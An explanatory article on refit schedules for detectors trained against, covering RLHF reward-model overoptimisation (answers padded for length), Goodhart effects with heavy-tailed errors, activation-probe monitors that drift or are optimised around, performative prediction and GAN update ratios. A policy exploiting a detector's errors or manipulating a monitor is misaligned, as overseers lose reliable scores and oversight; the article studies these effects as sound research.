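# How often a detector must be refit when a model is trained against it

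## Detectors whose scores are used for training

A detector is a learned model that scores whether an output has some property, such as whether a photograph is real or whether an answer is correct, honest or helpful. Developers use detectors to filter outputs, monitor deployed systems and train other models. In training, the developer repeatedly adjusts a second model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. Chatbots acquire much of their manner through one such procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of models best known for producing images, depend entirely on this kind of training.

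Developers learn the score from data because most tasks come without one. In the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a decision problem with no built-in score. The text so far, the possible next words and the effect of choosing each are known, but no rule awards points for a good paragraph as one does for winning a game.

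A detector's score is reliable only on outputs that resemble the data used to build it, and training the model changes its outputs. A detector is stale once its score no longer tracks the property it is meant to detect on the model's current outputs. Developers usually respond by refitting the detector, which means training it further, or again from scratch, on newer examples. The refresh schedule is the rule for when to refit. Some developers refit at every training step, while others use a frozen detector, which they never refit during the run.

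### The training loop

Suppose a company wants its chat model to give more helpful answers. It samples pairs of answers from the model, asks people which helped more, and fits a detector to their choices. In most pairs, people chose the longer answer because it contained a step or a warning that the shorter one left out. The detector therefore learns to score longer answers higher, which mostly works on the answers the company collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, names length as a feature that this kind of detector may learn.

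Training then runs in a loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the detector scores each answer. An optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then answers the next batch, and its answers come from a slightly different distribution.

The answers grow longer. At first the extra length may add content, but later it consists of restatements and disclaimers. The detector has hardly any examples of padded answers that people rejected, because the original model seldom wrote them. The score keeps rising while readers' opinion of the answers stalls or falls, a stage researchers call overoptimisation. Readers' opinion serves as the gold score here, the measure that is treated as the truth and that the policy does not train on.

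How a model is trained against a detector depends on the kind of output the model produces. An image is a grid of continuous values, so the gradient of the detector's score can pass back into the image generator. A language model chooses discrete words, which blocks that gradient. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, therefore uses the score as a reward. Its algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

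Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers does not prevent the decline. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why. Even with unlimited labels, the detector that best fits the starting policy's answers has a loss on a later policy's answers at least as large as that of a detector fitted to those later answers. The two losses are typically equal only at the first training step. The gap exists because the detector can only approximate human judgement, and the best approximation depends on which answers it is evaluated on. A million more comparisons between the company's original answers would refine its estimate of how length and helpfulness are related in those answers, but would add very little information about padding.

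### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far a policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. For a current policy p and a starting policy q, it is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)) over all outputs y, in units called nats.

In a simplified example, the chat model can give only a short answer or a long one, and at the start it gives a long one 10% of the time. If training raises this to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. At 90% it is about 1.76 nats, and with no change it is zero. If long answers had started at 1%, the divergence at 50% would be about 1.61 nats, so the measure rises steeply when a policy moves towards outputs that were rare at the start. The detector also has the fewest examples of those outputs. The divergence doesn't measure quality, because it depends only on the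 probabilities and would be the same if the two outcomes were "polite" and "rude".

Developers commonly build the measure into the training objective. Training then maximises the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, where the developer chooses β. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which explains RLHF to economists, compares the KL term to an adjustment cost.

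The protection this gives depends on β, the weight of the penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled so that the total is one. If the only two outputs are a long answer and an equally helpful short one, and the detector scores the long one a point higher, the share of long answers rises from 10% to about 45% with β at 0.5, and to about 86% with β at 0.25. The penalty limits how much the policy gains from the detector's error but does not correct the error.

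### Discriminators

A discriminator reads a finished output and estimates whether it came from the policy or from a set of reference examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced this arrangement in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They call the policy the generator, and they compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

No one has to label the images by hand, because it is already known which came from the dataset and which from the generator. The same is true of text. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines human demonstrations with automatic checks of correctness, labels the policy's responses 0 and the human ones 1. Chi and colleagues train a detector to distinguish a student model's answers from its teacher's.

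A discriminator's correct score for a given output changes whenever the generator changes. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator scores an output x at

D(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_gen(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of x in the reference data and under the generator. Return to the chat model, and let 30% of the reference answers be long. While the policy writes long answers 10% of the time, the best score for a long answer is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the policy gains by writing more of them. Once it writes them 60% of the time, the best score is 0.33 and the incentive has reversed. A discriminator frozen at the start would still return 0.75.

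Frequent refitting corrects the drift towards longer answers, but only to the level found in the reference answers. A discriminator measures how closely an answer resembles the references, so it rewards padding if the references are padded.

Refitting a detector takes extra computation but no extra sampling, because the training loop has just produced outputs from the current policy. For images, the extra computation can be a single gradient step. It can be greater for text. Chi and colleagues start their discriminator from the student's own weights and add a layer that outputs one number, so they train two networks of about the same size side by side. Someone also has to write the references or query a teacher model for them before training starts.

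### Reward models

A reward model, such as the company's helpfulness detector, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for the answer's quality or correctness. Builders usually make one by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that has a single output.

Its labels are judgements, most often comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score r and that

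P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. When a reward model is refit in the middle of a run, the average score can therefore fall from 4.2 to 3.6 even if the answers did not get worse.

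People are the original source of labels and the most expensive. The RLHF textbook from Manning lists two difficulties with preference data: it is costly and complex to collect, and it must be collected on outputs of the model in training. The second difficulty makes the cost recur, because comparisons bought one month describe a policy that has changed by the next.

A stronger language model can make the comparisons at much lower cost, but its biases then pass into the reward model. When answers can be checked, a rule can help. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one for mathematics that compares the policy's final answer with a known solution. The rule seldom accepts a wrong answer but misses correct ones in unexpected formats, so *Cooper* uses it to pick out a correct answer from the policy's outputs. An assistant model then rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result,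 and the pair serves as one labelled comparison. No human takes part, but the invented mistake may look quite unlike the mistakes the policy makes.

A detector can also be refit without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons and weight each one by the probability of its two answers under the current policy, divided by their probability under the starting policy. If long answers have gone from 10% to 50% of the policy's output, a comparison between two long answers now counts 25 times as much as it did, and one between two short answers about a third as much. Because the weights only change how much each old comparison counts, the refit can't cover a form of padding that appears in none of the old answers. The method also still requires retraining the reward model, which Ackermann and colleagues consider infeasible after every policy update, so they do it in stages.

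### Activation probes

An activation probe reads a language model's internal state instead of its text. As the model processes a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fit a small classifier to the activations at one middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens.

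Probes take little compute to run because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model of comparable ability could double the compute needed to serve each request. Probes are also quick to fit. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes inside a live model, reports that fitting probes to 2,000 comments with the small model GPT-2 took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent collecting activations. Fitting takes longer with larger models and longer texts.

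*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough to train a probe. It also reports that real labelled conversations are scarce for the properties developers most want to monitor, so another language model usually writes the examples.

Probes also have a weakness that detectors of finished text lack, because the same sentence produces different activations when the policy's weights change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes probes as tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model. A probe can therefore become inaccurate either because the policy writes things the probe's examples never covered or because it writes the same things but represents them differently. In the company's case, a helpfulness probe inside the policy could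 give rising scores to an answer whose wording had not changed.

One way to avoid the second problem is to run the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and read the activations there. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that, even with this design, training can optimise the text itself.

### Updating a detector and restoring its accuracy

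How often a developer updates a detector doesn't show how well the detector tracks its property after each update. Only a comparison with the gold score on fresh outputs can establish that. Descriptions of training methods tend to report the update frequency, which readers can easily mistake for evidence of accuracy.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a frozen probe with one trained for some further steps after every change to the policy and one fitted from scratch after every change. Both kinds of refit use the current policy's activations on the same labelled texts as the first fit. A refitted probe therefore keeps up with changes in how the policy represents those texts, but the refit includes no labelled examples of what the policy has since begun to write.

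Suppose the company refits its reward model every night. If it reuses the original comparisons unweighted, length still predicts which answer people chose, so the refit reward model still rewards length. If it collects new comparisons of current answers but has them judged by a stronger model that also favours long answers, the reward model still rewards length even though its data is current. New comparisons by people who notice the padding could change the score, if there are enough of them and the fit runs long enough to learn from them.

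A frozen detector can also remain accurate for a whole run if the policy stays close to its starting point, or if the features the detector learned still indicate the property in the new outputs. Refitting can fix only some failures. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) observes that an updated model may still encode a distinction that the old probe no longer reads reliably. Refitting can recover the distinction in that case. But if the policy no longer encodes the distinction at the probe's layer, refitting the probe at that layer won't recover it, however often it is done.

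## How far a policy can move before its detector fails

A detector becomes less reliable during training for two reasons. The policy drifts away from the examples the detector was fitted on, as already described, and training selects for outputs that the detector overrates, even among outputs similar to those examples. Refitting helps much more with the drift than with the selection.

### Drift away from the detector's examples

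Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that when a policy drifts, the detector's average error on the policy's current outputs is at most the detector's root-mean-square error on its training data multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is the square root of the average of (p/q)² over the training data, where p is an output's probability under the current policy and q is its probability in the training data.

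When the chat model starts out giving long answers 10% of the time, its coverage factor rises from 1 to about 1.7 when half its answers are long, and to 2.8 when 90% are. If long answers had started at 1%, the factor at 50% would be about 5.0. Yet KL divergence is larger for the move from 10% to 90% (1.76 nats) than for the move from 1% to 50% (1.61 nats). A developer who watched only KL divergence would therefore think the move from 1% to 50% was the smaller one, even though it has the higher error ceiling.

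The ceiling is only an upper limit on the error, and a detector may do much better. A developer can't simply compute the ceiling, because Tang and colleagues measure the error against a true score that comparisons between answers don't provide. Part of their factor depends only on the prompts, so a detector can become unreliable because the training prompts differ from the labelled ones, even if the policy answers every prompt as it did before.

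### Selection of overrated outputs

Suppose a detector's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error. A very high score then probably comes partly from high quality and partly from a lucky error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if quality and error are normally distributed, the share of an above-average score that comes from quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has half the variance of quality, an answer that scores three points above average is, on average, two points better.

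Under these conditions the gold score lags behind the detector's score but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments and attribute the fall mainly to drift.

Selection can do far more damage when the detector's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that some policies then have arbitrarily high detector scores even though their KL divergence from the starting model is almost zero. Suppose the detector mistakenly gives one garbled answer a score of 10,000, and the starting policy produces that answer once in a billion attempts. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. The paper also shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, limiting the KL divergence guarantees a good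 outcome. No single distance is therefore safe for all detectors, and developers can seldom check the tails because extreme outputs rarely appear in a test set.

### A scaling law for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, measured how the gold score changes with distance. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of the smaller models and tracked both scores. Under reinforcement learning the gold score rose, peaked and fell along the curve

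gold score = d(a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score is zero at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted best, rather than by deriving it. They also checked that a fit to the early part of a run predicted the later part.

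The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold score peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where its value is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak comes at a distance of about 10.3, or 106 nats, and the gold score there is about 3.1. At a distance of 28 the policy is no better than when it started. The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. If b were 0.2, the policy could move to a distance of about 55 before the gold score began to fall.

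Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed with their size. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

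The distances don't apply to other ways of using a detector. When Gao and colleagues sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed a different curve, d(a − bd), and both the gains and the decline came at much smaller KL divergences. They also warned that the law might break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate their detector, which the GPT-3 models of 2022 could not do.

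### Refitting at equal distances

A developer whose policy is near the peak can stop there, or refit the detector on fresh labels and carry on. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to the second case. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d and trains against k detectors in turn, each for a distance of d/k, so that k = 1 stands for a frozen detector. Each stretch adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold score. The k stretches together give

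gold score = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Dividing the journey among k detectors therefore adds b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Detectors used | Distance covered by each | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 9.3 |

Each doubling of the number of detectors adds the same 2.1 points, but takes twice as many new detectors as the doubling before it. Adding detectors also lets the policy move further. Each detector has its own peak 10.3 units from where the policy began training against it, so k detectors put the overall peak at 10.3k units.

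The formula also gives a best number of detectors if each refit is counted as a loss of c, in the same units as the gold score. Gao and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated here from the formula. The net gain is b·d·log k − c(k − 1), which is greatest at k = b·d/c. In the example, six detectors (five refits) are best when c is 0.5, and three are best when c is 1. Each detector then covers a distance of c/b, however long the whole run is, so the calculation favours scheduling refits by how far the policy has moved since the last one. In the runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In runs like those, refitting after a fixed number of steps would give much the same schedule.

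Much of the effort in a refit goes into labeling. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

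The formula assumes that a and b stay constant from one detector to the next. In practice, answers late in training may be so alike that a new detector has trouble ranking them, which would raise b, whereas pooling the labels from every round could lower it. The formula also assumes that distances add, so two moves of 5 make 10. In terms of KL divergence, two moves of 25 nats each would leave the policy 100 nats from its start, which is true only if it keeps moving in the same direction. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, relaxed these assumptions in an experiment with repeated training and found that the gains diminished after about three rounds.

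Refitting also requires accurate labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the result, so labelling mistakes could not carry over into a refit. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and refitting on their new labels would repeat that mistake in every new detector.

The number of useful refits also has a limit, because the formula would otherwise predict an unlimited gold score for a policy that moved a fixed distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their law fails at very short distances, but they did not measure where. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a loose upper limit on the gain. If a score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the starting policy, no policy at distance d can raise its average by more than σ·d·√2. Gao and colleagues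 scaled their gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so training could raise the average by at most about 14.1 points at a distance of 10. The formula in the example exceeds that figure at 40 detectors and presumably becomes unreliable well before that.

Refitting does not change the a term, because log k multiplies only b. Gao and colleagues link a to selection on random error. A new detector has its own random errors, and the policy starts selecting for them as soon as training resumes. A newer detector would reduce this loss only if it were also more accurate.

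### Reweighting the original comparisons

The formula assumes new labels at every refit. Off-policy corrected reward modelling, a reweighting method from Ackermann and colleagues, reuses the original comparisons instead.

Ackermann and colleagues use a toy problem to illustrate that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs may not be enough. The policy picks a point on a plane, and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The detector is a network with only four hidden units, so it can fit the true reward near the starting policy or somewhere else, but not both at once. When the policy was trained against the frozen detector, its true reward rose and then fell. When they reweighted the old data and refit the detector after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

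They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after training against a frozen detector, 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. Two refits also beat a frozen detector in all five other pairings of model and task. The margin ranged from about 3 points on a chatbot task to 28 points for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, though each figure comes from a single run. In a longer run, the fourth refit added only half a point.

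A rival method in the comparison refits the detector on fresh outputs and makes up the labels by treating the policy's most common kind of answer as the better one. It averaged 57.1% across the three summarisation runs, below the frozen detector, but its results varied widely.

The contribution of the reweighting itself is less clear. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, which lets the policy move further. When they tested this change alone, with a frozen detector, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method with two refits reached 71.7% in the same set of single runs, so about two thirds of the gain required no refit.

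The weights were also nearly equal. The exact probability ratios for whole answers vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratios at 10 and raise them to the power 0.001, which limits each weight to about 1.002. A comparison whose answers have become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.9. Weaker flattening, with powers of up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement. None of the tests refit the detector on unweighted comparisons, so the remaining four points could come from the weights or from retraining the detector. The toy problem, where they left the weights unflattened, is better evidence for the principle than the language experiments.

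Two refits added 104 minutes (19%) to a 549-minute run and used no new labels. Refitting every 100,000 samples gave a better final score than refitting more often, and refitting every 10,000 did significantly worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function, a second network that estimates the policy's expected score, is the cause. They reset it at every refit, and its estimates remained poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples. A refit can therefore disrupt the policy's own training, as well as requiring labels and computation.

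### When repeated refitting settles

Even with unlimited labels, a developer who keeps refitting may never reach a detector that stays accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for any predictive model whose use changes the data it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting it on new data gives the same model.

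They prove that repeated refitting reaches a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss that the fit minimises, and β limits how fast the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten refits shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but the same reduction can take 66 refits if the factor is 0.9.

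If the data change too much in response to each new detector, refitting can continue forever without settling. Suppose the helpfulness detector rewards length and the policy responds by padding every answer. People reject the padding, so the refit detector penalises length and the policy gives curt answers. People reject those too, and the next detector rewards length again. Each detector is accurate on the data it was trained on, so refitting by the same procedure continues the cycle. Perdomo and colleagues construct a small example in which the outcome flips whenever the prediction crosses one half, and the refitted model alternates between 0 and 1. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems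 than refitting on the latest data alone.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Training the policy against a different detector might produce better answers, even if that detector fitted them less closely. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one are close together when ε is small and the loss is strongly curved. Their theorem defines "best" as having the lowest prediction error, so it does not cover the quality of the policy's outputs.

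The conditions fit language models poorly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same deployed model, here the detector, always leads to the same data. A developer could approximate this by restarting the policy from the same checkpoint after each refit and training it for the same length of time. A policy that continues training keeps behavior it learned against earlier detectors, so its outputs against the same detector can differ at different points in the run.

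A neural network's loss also lacks the required curvature in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions, which suits detectors because the policy responds to their scores, not their weights. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the original guarantee no longer holds if any one of its three conditions fails. The theorem still helps identify what to control. A stronger KL penalty, or fewer policy updates between refits, should make the policy react less to a change in the detector and so lower ε.

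### Refitting after every example or waiting

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for updating such models. In greedy deployment, the model is redeployed immediately after learning from a single example. In lazy deployment, the old version stays in use while the model learns from a batch of examples, and the batches grow each round.

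Both schedules converge when ε < γ/β, but lazy deployment uses fewer deployments and more examples. To reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments. Lazy deployment needs about 100 deployments and around a million examples if its batches grow with the square of the round number. These figures leave out constant factors. If the batches grow faster, the number of examples gets closer to the greedy figure.

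Whether greedy or lazy deployment works better also depends on how strongly the data react to the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated estimating an average that shifts in response to the estimate. Greedy deployment converged faster when the shift was weak, but lazy deployment did better when it was strong. In the greedy schedule, the pull towards the stable model is proportional to γ − εβ, which shrinks to zero as ε approaches the threshold. In the lazy schedule, each model is fitted to data whose distribution stays fixed until the next deployment.

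A simulation of credit scoring showed the same pattern, with a threshold of about 0.01. Greedy deployment was preferable at a sensitivity of 0.001. At 100, far outside the range of the proofs, lazy deployment did much better, and it improved further when the batches grew faster. If this carries over to policies, the more strongly a policy reacts to its detector, the more a developer gains by waiting for enough data to fit the detector properly. Ackermann and colleagues also found that longer gaps worked better in their language experiments, but they attribute this to the value function, not the strength of the reaction.

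Neither schedule can converge on a target that keeps moving for other reasons, such as a change in the training prompts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses stable points that shift over time. Its upper bound on the accumulated error of lazy deployment includes the total distance the stable point has moved, and its guarantee for greedy deployment requires the movements to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the round number.

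All these results assume that the data respond fully to each new model before the next example arrives, but a policy in training takes only a small step after each detector update. This is closer to the setting of convergence proofs for GANs, where the two networks learn at different speeds.

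## Discriminator updates per generator update in GANs

A GAN normally updates its discriminator at least once for every generator update, and some designs update it five times or more. These updates need no human labels, so researchers can choose whichever ratio trains best. The best ratio depends on the loss function and on how tightly the designer constrains the discriminator, and extra discriminator updates sometimes make the generator worse.

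### The objective and the training algorithm

The discriminator D scores an image from 0 (certainly generated) to 1 (certainly from the reference data). The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Both networks share one objective:

V = average of log D(x) over reference images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images.

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

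The formula already given for the best discriminator follows from looking at one image at a time. An image with probability p_ref in the reference data and p_gen under the generator contributes p_ref log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression in D is p_ref/D − p_gen/(1 − D), which is zero when

D / (1 − D) = p_ref / p_gen.

The best discriminator's odds that an image is real equal the image's probability under the real data divided by its probability under the generator, p_gen. If a generator update doubles p_gen for that image, the odds halve.

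With the best discriminator, the GAN objective V equals 2·JSD − 2 log 2, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's distribution and that of the reference data. JSD ranges from zero when the distributions are identical to log 2 when they do not overlap. In theory, training a generator against a perfectly refit discriminator therefore reduces this divergence. When the two distributions match, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

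Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm alternates between k discriminator steps and one generator step. Each discriminator step draws a batch of reference images and a batch of generated ones, then takes a gradient step that raises V. The generator step uses newly drawn random numbers. The discriminator keeps its weights from round to round, so it only has to adjust to the generator's latest small change. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, but their experiments used k = 1, which takes the least computation. Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial also recommended one step for each network, according to Sharma (2023), in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*.

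No general theory determines how many discriminator updates to make per generator update when the models are neural networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation problems, explains that the GAN objective lacks the curvature that classical convergence results require, so alternating updates can cycle or stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. It classes extra discriminator updates as a practical aid to training rather than an exact solution method.

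### Why a more accurate discriminator can give a worse gradient

Training the discriminator almost to its optimum before each generator update fails in practice, although in theory it is the best schedule. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) examined why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional design, for 1, 10 and 25 passes over the data. At each point they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator from the 25th pass, whose images looked very good.

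Their explanation is geometric. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values. Its possible outputs form a very thin surface in the space of all images, and photographs probably lie close to another thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable area, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. That discriminator outputs 0 for a generated image and for every image very close to it, so its score has zero slope there and gives the generator nothing to learn from.

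Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the gradient for discriminators that are merely close to perfect. If the discriminator's values and slopes are within ε of the perfect one's, the generator's gradient is smaller than

M·ε / (1 − ε),

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. The bound is about 0.11M when ε is 0.1, and about 0.01M when ε is 0.01. In their experiment, the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations. Such a discriminator is not stale, since it classifies the generator's current outputs correctly. Accuracy on fresh outputs is therefore not enough to make a detector useful for training when the policy learns from its gradient.

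Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy, training the generator to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. The discriminator's last step squashes a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the generator's loss with respect to that raw score has size D under the original loss and 1 − D under the alternative, so for an image with D = 0.001 the slope has size 0.001 under the original and 0.999 under the alternative.

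The alternative loss has a different problem when the discriminator is near-perfect. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if such a discriminator has small random errors, independent from image to image, the generator's gradient has infinite variance. They concede that the independence assumption is too strong. But when they repeated their experiment with this loss, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images noticeably worse. This did not happen when the generator had already converged.

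Adding random noise to both the real and generated images before they enter the discriminator makes the two distributions overlap. Even the best discriminator's output then changes gradually between them, which gives the generator a usable gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing the noise as training proceeds.

### Wasserstein critics

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the quantity that the detector estimates from the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the Wasserstein distance. This distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the reference points lie on a vertical line, and the generated points lie at the same heights on a parallel line a distance θ away. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer. The Jensen–Shannon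 divergence stays at log 2 until the lines coincide, so its gradient is zero and the generator can't use it to reduce the gap.

The detector in this design, called a critic, outputs any real number instead of a probability. Training raises its average score on reference images minus its average score on generated ones. The critic's slope needs a limit because the critic could otherwise increase this difference forever by scaling up all its scores. Arjovsky and colleagues limited it by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update.

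With a Wasserstein critic, more refitting helps, at least in principle. A critic closer to its optimum estimates the gradient of the Wasserstein distance more accurately, and that gradient does not vanish when the real and generated distributions do not overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues showed this with two bell curves, where the output of an ordinary discriminator trained to its optimum was flat over most of the range, while the critic's output formed a nearly straight slope.

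"Wasserstein GAN" also connects frequent refitting to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator does best by concentrating all its output on the highest-scoring images, which is the GAN version of overoptimisation against a frozen detector. A discriminator refit often enough to track the generator lowers the score of any image that the generator overproduces, so the generator no longer gains by overproducing it.

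Training a critic to its optimum at every step would be slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic updates per generator update in their algorithm. Their code varied the number. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), which closely follows that code, uses 100 critic updates at each of the first 25 generator steps and at one step in every 500 thereafter, and five at all other steps. That averages almost ten critic updates per generator step over the first 500 steps, and a little over five after that. The critic gets the most updates per step at the start, when it is still untrained, and an occasional burst later to help it catch up with the generator.

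The constraint on a critic limits how well it can perform, even when it is trained to its optimum. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) held the generator fixed and trained critics with clipped weights to their optimum on simple artificial data. The critics learned extremely simple functions that missed much of the data's structure, and more updates could not have helped because they were already at their optimum. The paper replaced clipping with a penalty on slopes that differ from one, and kept the default of five critic updates per generator update.

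### Ratios in published models

Few papers vary the ratio on its own. Two that do are *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) and *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced the image model BigGAN.

| Source | Discriminator updates per generator update | Alternatives |
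|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 1 | Left k open in the algorithm |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 5 | Bursts of 100 in the code |
| *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* | 5 | Left the number open in the algorithm |
| Miyato and colleagues | 1 or 5 | Varied the ratio in a separate test |
| Brock and colleagues | 2 | Tried 1 to 6 |

Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This caps the slope of the whole network. They compared it with weight normalisation, which rescales each row of a matrix to a fixed length, changing only the number of discriminator updates per generator update. More updates produced worse images with weight normalisation but not with spectral normalisation.

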